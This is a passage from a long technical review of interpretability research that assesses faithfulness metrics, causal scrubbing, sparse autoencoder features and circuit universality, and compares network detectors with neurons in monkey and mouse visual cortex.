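"Interpretability in the Wild" measured a circuit by itself using mean ablation, which replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the grammar, and removes the information about which name is repeated. The paper didn't set the outputs to zero because later parts of the model may rely on a head's usual output.

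They then asked three things of a circuit *C* in a model *M*:

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- Completeness: the two stay alike under damage. For every set *K* of parts in the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small.
- Minimality: every part matters. For each part *v*, there is some set *K* of other parts such that removing *v* as well as *K* changes *F* much more than removing *K* alone.

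An invented model shows why one criterion isn't enough. Heads A and B do the same job, so *F* is 4 if either is present and 0 if neither is. Head D does nothing.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, 4 against 4 | No. Without A, the circuit scores 0 and the model 4 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes. A matters once B is gone, and B once A is gone |
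| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No. Removing D never changes anything |

Leavitt and Morcos had objected that a neuron can look useless when it is removed if other neurons do the same job. Completeness tests for this kind of redundancy, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. When they removed all the name movers at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else took over the copying. They added these backup heads to the circuit.

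The finished circuit reached 87% of the full model's performance, and each head accounted for at least 1% of that performance. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and measured the gap between their scores. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they sampled them. The gap was small for random subsets and whole classes of heads, but a search that added heads one at a time to widen it found subsets where it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score. They reported that the circuit failed this test, the hardest they had devised.

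A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. On faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have ranked higher, even though it was the less accurate account.

### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Faithfulness measures whether researchers have found the right parts of a network, but not whether they have understood what those parts do. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, tests that understanding, starting from a precise hypothesis about what each part represents. If the hypothesis is right, a part's activation on one input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input for which it represents the same thing. The method therefore replaces activations throughout the network with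 activations from other inputs, in every way the hypothesis permits, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

For example, a network might receive three numbers and have to answer yes if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and nothing else matters. For the input (5, 0, 7), the method may take A's activation from (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, and B's from (1, 2, 6), since neither 0 nor 2 is. The correct answer is still yes after these swaps.

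| What the parts really do | A on (8, 0, 4) | B on (1, 2, 6) | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checks the first number, B the second | Yes | No | Yes |
| A checks the second number, B the first | No | No | No |

Both networks answer every ordinary input correctly. The swap exposes the second one, because its parts do not do what the hypothesis claims.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small model that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Scores were scaled so that 100% is the loss of the intact model and 0% is the loss when the labels are shuffled. Testing two different pairs of claims about the model's mechanism gave scores of 88% and 84%, and testing all three claims together gave 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to be wrong.

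The second case was induction heads, which, after seeing A followed by B, predict B when A appears again. An earlier Anthropic paper had supported its account of these heads with six lines of evidence, an approach similar to the Distill thread's. Redwood Research tested a simple version of the mechanism in a two-layer model and recovered only 35% of the performance. The figure rose to 86% after several revisions, one of which let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. The result shows that a natural explanation can leave out much of a mechanism, but it doesn't refute the Anthropic paper, which studied other models.

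The meaning of such a percentage is less clear. In the comments under the post, one of the method's developers later wrote that they had thought they knew how to interpret these numbers but no longer did. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, while 50% might mean that it was mostly right but missing some minor factors, or that it was basically wrong.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. If every curve in a set of photographs were the rim of a clock, the hypotheses "detects curves" and "detects clocks" would permit the same swaps and get the same score. The older method of testing with drawn curves, used in June 2020, could distinguish between them.

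### Five claims about a single feature

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) stayed closest to the Distill approach. The Anthropic team, which included Olah, cited the curve study's use of causality, generality and purity as an example of how to make a claim about a feature concrete. The team worked on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, many of which respond to unrelated things. Instead of studying the neurons, it used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, to extract 4,096 features and studied those.

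For several of these features, Bricken and colleagues tried to establish five claims:

1. Specificity: when the feature is active, the proposed context is usually present.
2. Sensitivity: when the context is present, the feature is usually active.
3. Downstream effect: the feature changes the model's output in a way that fits the context.
4. The feature isn't simply one of the neurons.
5. Universality: the same method finds a similar feature in another model.

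The first two correspond to precision and recall, which Cammarata and colleagues had declined to report for 3b:379 because their labels were too unreliable. A program can do the labelling for a feature that responds to Arabic script, because the script has its own ranges of character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. The share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at activations above 5. Bricken and colleagues also reused the expected-value plot from the curve study and found that most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic script.

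Sensitivity was lower. The feature missed the common prefix that means "the", where a different Arabic feature fired. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation correlated with the program's Arabic score at 0.74.

To test the feature's downstream effect, the researchers subtracted it from the model's activations and found that the model predicted Arabic tokens less well. This evidence is more independent than much of the curve study's, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output. If the feature reflected only a pattern in the text, there would be no reason to expect that removing it would worsen those predictions in particular.

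The evidence for universality is weaker. A second model, trained on the same text from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with those of the original feature at 0.91. Olah and colleagues had warned in 2020 that correlated features need not be the same. These two features also had matching effects on the output, which strengthens the evidence, but comparing two models with the same design and data is an easy test of universality.

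Bricken and colleagues said they picked these features because they were easy to analyse. The numerical version of the argument can be made only where someone can define the context exactly, and no simple program can recognise text about fantasy games. Like such text, curves in photographs are harder to define exactly than Arabic script.

### Intervening on a traced circuit

By 2026, researchers had tools that automatically trace circuits through learned features, which makes it easy to produce a convincing diagram. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead, and tested their circuits by intervention. They defined planning as having an internal representation of a future word that causes the model to produce both that word and a context that suits it.

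One of their prompts ends "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a". The traced circuit contained features for "accountant" that fed into features promoting "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested these links in several ways:

- They set the planning features to zero in cases where the model had chosen the right article. Performance fell on the "an" cases and hardly changed on the "a" cases.
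- They multiplied the features by five where the model had failed. Performance on the "an" cases improved drastically.
- They did the same to randomly chosen features. Zeroing these occasionally did harm, but multiplying them did not help.
- They boosted the planning features again while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the planning features work largely through the intermediate ones, as the diagram implied.

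The uneven result is consistent with the explanation, since "a" is the more common article and a model can default to it. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often selected a rhyme ahead of time. Hanna and Ameisen did not count this as planning under their definition, because they found no sign that even the large models shaped the line to fit the rhyme.

Labelling the features still depends partly on the texts that activate them most, the kind of evidence that failed in the BERT study. A feature counted as planning-relevant if it promoted the planned word or if the word appeared in five of the ten texts that activated it most. The interventions make up for much of this weakness, because a mislabelled feature would not be expected to affect "an" in particular.

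A traced diagram describes a simplified stand-in for the network, so it can be consistent with itself but wrong about the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, tests for this by comparing the diagram's predicted influence of one feature on another with the measured effect of ablating the first feature in the original. Nobody made this comparison for the expanded weights of the curve circuit, which leave out a ReLU.

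### Predicting mistakes

*Zoom In* had proposed that understanding a circuit should let someone predict the effect of an unfamiliar change. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design sentences that should make GPT-2 small fail. The circuit detects which name is repeated and favors the other, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence instead repeated the name that was already repeated, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. They acknowledged that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

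In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, which left few enough connections to read. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. Mean-ablating everything outside these circuits preserved performance, while ablating only the circuits severely harmed it.

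One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long enough list should therefore dilute the signal until the model treats a nested list as a flat one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the error follows from the averaging, which a looser description such as "counts brackets" would leave out. However, this evidence covers only one circuit, and Gao and colleagues had chosen the three circuits they interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity.

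### The four claims and their later measures

The later measures cover the curve study's four claims unevenly:

| Claim about the curve neurons | Nearest later measure | What has no numerical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Causality: the neuron responds to the curve itself | Causal scrubbing, which swaps everything in the input that should not matter | Separating properties that always occur together in the data |
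| Generality: it responds to many kinds of curve | Sensitivity, 0.74 as a correlation for the Arabic feature | Breadth across kinds of stimulus that the dataset lacks |
| Purity: it has no second function | Specificity, 81% for the Arabic feature | A rare second trigger outside the dataset |
| Family: the neurons together cover every orientation | None. Completeness concerns groups of parts, but not whether they cover a range | The claim as a whole |
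| Not among the four: the network uses the feature | Downstream effect, faithfulness, completeness and minimality | None, but nobody had computed these for the curve neurons in the thread |

The meaning of "causal" changes between the first row and the last. Cammarata and colleagues tested whether a curve causes the neuron to fire, while most later work tests whether the component causes the network's output. A feature can pass one test and fail the other, so the newer numbers add to the curve evidence instead of replacing it.

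The later studies specified which results would count against their claims. A subset of heads could violate completeness, a swap could lower the score, or a random feature could work as well as the chosen one. Some of these results occurred. In the curve study, by contrast, when photographs excited 3b:379 without an obvious curve, the researchers looked for a fainter one.

### What the scores depend on

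The choice of ablation method can decide the score. Suppose a head's output always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, the variation is irrelevant to the task, and the next part of the network subtracts 5. Setting the head's output to zero shifts the result of that subtraction by about 5 and probably ruins the answer, so the head looks essential. Replacing the output with its average of 5.0 shifts the result by at most 0.2, so the head looks unimportant. Redwood Research preferred to replace the output with the head's output on another input, because that keeps the normal variation but breaks its link to the correct answer.

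*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) measured how much the choice of ablation method affects faithfulness scores. Faithfulness changed when the researchers ablated the connections outside a circuit instead of the components. It was systematically lower when they swapped in activations from another input than when they used averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for components. Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. With another procedure, researchers might have found a different circuit and concluded that the model uses a different algorithm. Gao and colleagues likewise called mean ablation an imperfect measure and thought full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

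A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the test inputs, much as a neuron's top examples depend on the dataset. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2 for the task Wang and colleagues had studied. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on a variant with filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people. These circuits kept only 5% of the model's connections, so the figures don't apply to the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues traced by hand.

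There is also no agreed threshold for passing. Wang and colleagues required the gaps to be "small" without saying how small. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned similar criteria into formal statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. One of them, the Docstring circuit, passed the minimality test. For two of the six, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

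## 2021–2026: later checks in other networks and in animal brains

When the Circuits thread ended in April 2021, its case for universality rested mostly on similar-looking neurons in a handful of image classifiers. Researchers have since compared networks with one another and with animal brains. Matching individual units can show that two systems share a feature, and comparing circuits can show that they compute it in the same way. A single similarity score for two whole layers is the easiest comparison, but it doesn't show either of these things.

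### Matching single units

The forerunner of these studies, *Convergent Learning* (2015), predates the Circuits thread. In it, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained copies of an AlexNet-style classifier on ImageNet from different random starting weights. They ran the same photographs through the copies and correlated every unit in one network with every unit in another. They then paired the units in two ways. The first matched each unit with the one it correlated with most, so several units could share a partner. The second used each partner only once and maximized the total correlation.

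An invented case with two units in each network shows why the procedures can disagree:

| | Unit B1 | Unit B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Unit A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

With free choice, A1 and A2 both pick B1. With strict pairing, A1 gets B2 and A2 gets B1, because 0.80 + 0.85 is more than 0.90 + 0.10. A disagreement like this suggests the networks divide the same information between their units differently.

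Li and colleagues found that some features appeared reliably in every copy and others did not. They also found small groups of units that covered the same subspace in two networks, although the individual units pointed in different directions. Later studies with larger networks and better baselines mostly confirmed this mixed result.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, extended the search to eight vision models that had little in common. The models included a ResNet-50 trained on category labels, another trained to match images with captions, models trained without labels, and three that generate images. The researchers produced pictures with a generator, fed them to the other models, and correlated the activations at every position. They kept pairs of units in which each was among the other's best matches. Units with counterparts in all the models responded to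 recognizable things, such as particular parts of an object, even in the models trained without labels.

The range of models makes this much better evidence that features recur across tasks than the thread's few "candidate" neurons in a network trained on scenes. Comparing activations position by position is also stricter than comparing one number per image. But it doesn't fully answer the objection Olah and colleagues raised in 2020, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would activate in much the same places. The method also collects matching units and gives little information about the rest, so it can show that shared units exist but not that they are typical.

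In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how common it is for a neuron to recur across models. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random initialization, correlating the activations of every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens of text. To correct for accidental matches, they took each neuron's highest correlation with a neuron in another model and subtracted its highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. For example, a neuron with correlations of 0.75 and 0.20 counts as universal because the difference is 0.55.

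Only 1% to 5% of the neurons passed, which would be about 370 to 1,840 in a model the size of GPT-2 small (36,864 neurons). Those neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families, such as neurons that respond to particular letters or to a position in the text. Some also had the same function in each model, such as making the next-word prediction more or less certain.

This result is evidence against the claim that networks in general learn the same neurons, especially since these five models had the same design and training text. It is weaker evidence against the claim that networks learn the same features. With superposition, two models could contain the same features but spread them differently over their neurons, and comparing single neurons would then miss almost all of these shared features.

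### Learned features instead of neurons

Sparse autoencoders offer a way around this difficulty because they identify directions instead of neurons. In an early success, the Anthropic team's Arabic-script feature recurred in a second one-layer model. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) went further in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* by training one set of features for several vision models at once. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into the shared features, and its own decoder, which turns the features back into activations. In each training step, one model's encoder produces the features and every decoder is trained to reconstruct its own model's activations from them. A feature is useful only if what one model detects helps to predict the other models' activations.

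The shared features ranged from colours and textures to parts and whole objects, which shows that the models have a good deal of information in common and that much of it is recognizable. But the training procedure rewards shared features, so it was partly designed to find them. The method is a good way to produce candidates, each of which would need separate checks in the individual models.

A more basic problem is that ordinary autoencoders can learn different features each time they are trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only the random start. With an autoencoder of about 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Features also differed between runs for other layers, models and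 datasets. One older type of autoencoder was more stable than the type then considered best. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Both runs used the same language model, so the disagreement comes from the sparse autoencoders, and it limits what they can show about universality. If two runs on the same model share 30% of their features, a 20% overlap between runs on different models is fairly close to the most one could expect. Comparing the 20% with 100% would wrongly suggest that the models have little in common. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reported the same instability for vision models and reduced it by requiring every learned direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

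Part of the disagreement may arise because some features, such as curve orientation, vary continuously around a circle and so can't be captured by a single direction. Suppose a layer represents orientation as a circle in two dimensions and an autoencoder has four directions to cover it. The directions will probably end up 90 degrees apart, but nothing determines where the first one goes. One run might place them at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and another at 45, 135, 225 and 315. Every direction in the first run is then 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the second, a cosine similarity of only 0.71, although both runs describe the circle equally well.

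Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested autoencoders that group directions into blocks, so that one block can represent a whole circle or other curved surface. On artificial data with known factors, ordinary autoencoders split each multidimensional factor into pieces and explained only about 53% of the variation in each. The block versions explained 93% to 97%, out of a possible 99%. In InceptionV1, where the true factors are unknown, Fel and colleagues found that the curve neurons all read from one continuous curve manifold, a low-dimensional surface within the layer's activations.

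*High-Low Frequency Detectors* had already noted that the detectors' orientations vary slightly between networks. If two networks represent the same circle of orientations but place their neurons at different points on it, pairing the neurons one by one will understate what the networks share, so it is better to compare the two circles.

### Similar layers without similar features

Whole-layer scores avoid the question of which unit to compare. A common one, centered kernel alignment, comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues. Let X and Y be tables of the activations of two layers on the same images, with one row for each image and one column for each neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. The linear version of the score is

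‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score is 1 if one layer is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other.

Suppose network A has one neuron for curves, with activation *c*, and one for fur, with activation *f*, and the two vary equally and independently. Network B has two neurons with activations (*c* + *f*)/√2 and (*c* − *f*)/√2. B's layer is a rotation of A's, so the score is exactly 1. But B has no curve neuron, because each of its neurons has a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with both *c* and *f*.

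When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of a real network, the layer lost most of its detectors, but it would still have a perfect similarity score against the original.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that networks are converging on one shared representation of the world. They compared 78 vision models by checking whether images that are close neighbours in one model are also close neighbours in another, and found that the more capable models were more alike. Vision and language models also became more alike as they improved. The highest score between a vision model and a language model was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers were unsure whether this showed weak alignment or strong alignment with a lot of noise.

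Even a much higher score would be weak evidence about curve detectors, because two models could represent exactly the same photographs as similar without having any corresponding neurons, directions or circuits. Such scores are evidence against the extreme view that every network represents images in its own unrelated way, but few sceptics of the thread held that view.

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) measured how far each dimension of a network's activity recurred in other networks, which is more informative than giving each layer one number. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its resemblance to human brain scans. However, these dimensions are statistical summaries of a layer and need not correspond to features that anyone could name.

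### One task, several circuits

The claim about circuits is harder to test because someone must first understand the computation in each network. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) chose tasks simple enough for this in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group. A simple example is adding numbers modulo 7, where 3 + 6 gives 2 because the count starts again after 6. One harder task they used was combining two reorderings of five objects.

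Their account of the networks relies on a standard piece of mathematics. Every element of a group can be represented by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns its inputs *a* and *b* into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

trace( R(*a*) × R(*b*) × R(*c*)⁻¹ ),

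where R is the representation and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

For addition modulo 7, the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes 2 cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7). The whole number *k* says which representation the network uses, and several choices work. For 3 + 6:

| Candidate answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 |
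|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −0.45 |
| 5 | −1.80 | 1.25 |

Both versions rank the correct answer first, but they rank the wrong answers differently and their neurons respond to different patterns in the inputs. In the trained networks, the researchers could list the representations available for each group, and each network used some of them. The family of possible circuits was therefore universal, but the representations a network used, and the order in which it learned them, varied between runs.

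Some networks do not even use methods from a shared family. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, reported that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could lead it to a qualitatively different method of modular addition, and that a single network could run several methods side by side. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) disputed the matrix account for permutations and described networks that sort the inputs according to the group's subgroups. This dispute points to a difficulty with the stricter test that Olah and colleagues proposed, because researchers have to agree on what one network is doing before they can say that two have the same circuit. Here they disagreed about networks with one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely.

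Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found some encouraging evidence in larger models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed several circuits, including the one that picks "Mary" over "John", through the training of language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads that did a given job sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and models of different sizes used similar kinds of heads. The models all had the same basic design and training text, so this is a much narrower test than "across models and tasks" implies.

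None of these studies compares the weights of curve or frequency detectors. For vision, the best evidence about circuits is still the thread's own factorization of high-low frequency detectors in several networks.

### Why a discovery in the brain would count for more

Even when their designs differ, most artificial vision models learn from photographs that people took and chose to put online, and engineers train them with the same few methods. A feature that recurs in all of them could come from any of these shared causes. A mouse doesn't learn to see from such photographs or from ImageNet labels, so if its visual cortex contained the same feature, the most likely shared cause would be the structure of the visual world.

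Olah and colleagues thought it would be "extremely strong evidence" if networks predicted an unknown feature that biologists then found. The order matters because anyone who compares a newly described brain cell with enough families of network neurons will probably find a match by accident, as in the search for matching neurons in other networks. Naming one family in advance prevents researchers from choosing the best match afterward.

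Brains and convolutional networks aren't completely independent, because ideas about the visual cortex inspired the networks' design. Also, a match for one feature would support universality for that feature, but wouldn't show that the other families in InceptionV1 have counterparts.

### Curvature in monkeys and in AlexNet

The curve detectors could not provide such a prediction, because physiologists had already described neurons tuned to curved outlines in monkey area V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in 1999 and 2001. The most careful comparison with a network also predates the thread. For *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, researchers at the University of Washington measured the responses of 22,096 AlexNet units to the 362 stimuli from the monkey experiments, which were 51 simple shapes in up to eight rotations.

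They described each unit with the model that physiologists had used for V4. A unit prefers a certain curvature at a certain place on a shape's outline. For a point on the outline with curvature *c* at angle *a* round the shape's centre, the model's response is the product of two bell curves:

exp(−(*c* − *μ*c)² / 2*σ*c²) × exp(−(*a* − *μ*a)² / 2*σ*a²).

The parameters *μ*c and *μ*a are the preferred curvature and angle, and *σ*c and *σ*a set how much deviation the unit tolerates. Unit 113 in the second convolutional layer preferred a sharp convex point at 135 degrees, the upper left, with a *σ*a of 23 degrees. For a point of the same sharpness at 181 degrees, two *σ*a away, the model predicts a response of exp(−2), or 14% of the maximum. Across the 362 shapes, the fitted model's predictions correlated with the unit's responses at 0.78, a good fit by the standard of V4 neurons.

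The researchers also tested an AlexNet with random weights. Only 14% of its units reached a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the upper range that the trained network and the monkey neurons shared. This control, which the curve study lacked, shows that the tuning comes largely from training rather than from the network's architecture. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, the fits collapsed, so the model can't fit arbitrary responses.

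A V4 neuron also keeps its preferences when the shape moves within its receptive field, and many AlexNet units failed this second test. When the shapes moved 13 pixels left, unit 113 still responded at 87% of its maximum strength, but its preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to its preferences at the centre. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers matched or exceeded typical V4 neurons on this measure. The unit closest to the best V4 neurons on both tests was in the second-to-last layer, and the photographs that activated it most showed starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears.

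The researchers compared how well the curvature model and the best single AlexNet unit predicted each V4 neuron's responses, using data held back from the fitting. The curvature model predicted better for 56 of the 109 neurons and an AlexNet unit for the other 53, but most of the differences were too small to be reliable.

An experimenter using only these shapes could thus mistake some AlexNet units for V4 neurons. This is weaker evidence that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 have counterparts in the monkey. Those detectors sit in early layers and respond to an arc at a given orientation, whether or not the arc is part of an object's outline. The V4 neurons respond to a curve at a given place on the outline of an object. Both kinds of neuron get called curve detectors because an arc at the top of a disc fits both descriptions, but the shared name makes the match look closer than it is.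 In AlexNet's second layer, the V4-like units often responded as well to lines and textures, such as the pattern on a bedspread, as to the edges of objects. Units selective for object outlines came in later layers.

### Two-part receptive fields in mice

High-low frequency detectors, which some neuroscientists had suggested as a candidate in 2020, were a better test. The closest match comes from the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, the first cortical stage of vision. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) applied feature visualization with a diversity term to living mice, to find images that excite each neuron strongly while looking as different from one another as possible.

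Researchers cannot directly compute the derivative of a mouse neuron's response with respect to a pixel, so they used a neural network as a stand-in. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs and recorded thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to optimize one image that excited each neuron most, and 20 more that differed as much as possible in their pixels but kept at least 85% of the first image's predicted response. On the second day, they showed these images to the same neurons.

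Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, compared with the 85% the network had predicted. The researchers also tested images that were closer to the best image than the varied ones were, made by adding random changes or found by searching through photographs. These produced only 55% and 63%, respectively, of the response to the varied images, so the optimizer had found particular changes that the neurons tolerate, not just small ones.

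Some neurons behaved like the classic cells that Hubel and Wiesel had described. In many others, the receptive field had two parts, one that responded to a particular pattern in a fixed place and one that responded to any patch of a particular texture. Images that Ding and colleagues built by combining a fixed pattern with a patch of texture in this way evoked 86% of the response to the freely optimized images. Images made entirely from texture patches evoked only 31%.

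Several checks support the division into two parts. Removing the fixed part from a neuron's best image reduced the neuron's response to 74%, and removing the texture part reduced it to 33%. Electrode recordings gave similar results to the original calcium imaging, so the pattern probably doesn't come from signals leaking between neighbouring cells. Images with the two parts overlaid instead of side by side worked less well on the model. The two parts also did not correspond to a receptive field's centre and surround.

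The frequency of the patterns links these neurons to the Distill neurons. In about 77% of neurons, the sliding texture was finer than the fixed pattern, and in about 5% it was coarser. To test whether neurons prefer boundaries between fine and coarse areas, the researchers used photographs of birds with marked outlines and filled each bird and its background with stripes that could differ in width, angle, both or neither. The model predicted that 99.1% of the neurons would prefer an image with a boundary to one with uniform stripes. The predicted best boundary was a change of width alone for 39.2% of neurons, angle alone for 21.6%, and both for 38.3%.

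These boundary preferences come from the stand-in network, not from recordings. This weakens the comparison between brains and convolutional networks, because the stand-in is itself a convolutional network and might be biased towards such patterns. To partly address this, the researchers simulated classic simple and complex cells, trained the same kind of network on their responses and repeated the test. Most of the simulated cells preferred uniform stripes, so the procedure doesn't produce boundary preferences by itself.

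### How good the match is

Ding and colleagues wrote that the two-part cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors and suggested that this "may be a common feature" of biological and artificial vision. They had gone further in a preprint of the same work. In the abstract, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system. The published abstract leaves out the comparison with artificial networks. The more cautious version is the right one, as a comparison of the details shows:

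| Property | High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 | Two-part neurons in mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine pattern beside a coarse one | In all fifteen neurons | In about 77% of neurons |
| The fine side | Draws on inputs for fine patterns in general, at almost any angle | Prefers one texture, in any position |
| The coarse side | Draws on inputs for smooth patterns in general | Prefers one pattern in a fixed place |
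| Orientations | The family covers the full circle | Not reported |
| Share of neurons | 15 of 256 in the layer | Most of those tested |
| Inputs | Fine-texture inputs on one side, smooth inputs on the other | Not reported |
| Connection with boundaries | Feeds later boundary detectors | Prefers images that contain boundaries |

The resemblance holds in the first and last rows, but in the rows between them the mouse neurons look more selective. When the researchers replaced the fixed part with random pieces of photographs, the response fell to 55%, and when they swapped in another neuron's texture, it fell to 74%. The response of a detector of frequency contrast alone should fall less. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, since the replacements may also have had the wrong frequency.

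The wiring evidence is also inconclusive. The team used a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse with a microscopic map of the connections between its neurons. Neurons on the receiving end of a connection tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed them, but the effect was small. On the team's index of tolerance, the average increase was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for neighbouring pairs without a connection, and the data covered only 19 sending neurons. This fits a general picture in which simple cells feed more flexible ones, but it doesn't show that fine-texture cells connect on one side and smooth-texture cells on the other, as a matching circuit would require.

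The discovery also only partly matched the kind of prediction that Olah and colleagues had described. Their essay named high-low frequency detectors as a candidate three years before the first mouse preprint appeared in 2023, which avoids the worst selection problem. But nobody wrote down beforehand what would count as such a detector in a brain, and the mouse team noticed the likeness only after seeing what the optimizer had found. The two lines of work were also in contact, since Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the mouse study, was thanked by Olah and colleagues in 2020 for discussing links with neuroscience.

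A simple, direct test would be to run the mouse team's procedure on 3a:136 and its relatives and see whether their images also split into a fixed part and a sliding part. The reverse test would show mice the fine-and-coarse drawings from the thread while recording their neurons. Until someone does this, the mouse result is moderate evidence that vision systems of very different origin come to mark boundaries by a change of spatial frequency, and much weaker evidence that they do so with the same feature.

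### Which form of the claim survives

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Olah and colleagues made in 2020. Image networks with different designs repeatedly learn similar families of low-level features, including edges, curves and contrasts between high and low frequency, and animal brains have cells that respond to similar patterns. The families recur more reliably than the individual features in them, which differ in number and orientation between networks.

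Outside the early layers of vision networks, the claim holds for a minority of single units. The Rosetta study shows that this minority includes units for object parts in very different models, and results from GPT-2 suggest that it can be as small as one neuron in a hundred. For directions found by autoencoders, the share is unknown because the method's results aren't yet consistent enough to measure it.

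The claim that circuits recur across networks has the least support. Networks trained on toy arithmetic may learn different solutions from a common set, and sometimes they don't share even that set. In vision, even the curve circuit, which the group understood best, has no published counterpart in a second network. The "periodic table of visual features" that the group hoped for would therefore be well filled only in its first few rows, and researchers would have to study most of the rest of each network separately.

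## 2024–2026: the curve detectors examined again with learned features

Superposition makes it hard to match neurons between networks, and it also affects what researchers can learn from the neurons of a single network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues found it in InceptionV1, where a car feature was spread over dog neurons, and linked it to polysemantic neurons such as 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars. They called these neurons a major challenge for the circuits project. They hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network so that each meaning got its own unit, or to train networks that don't mix meanings.

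Starting in 2024, researchers returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, which do something close to unfolding. They began with the curve detectors, the neurons for which unfolding seemed least necessary.

### Why arguments about neurons inherit the problem

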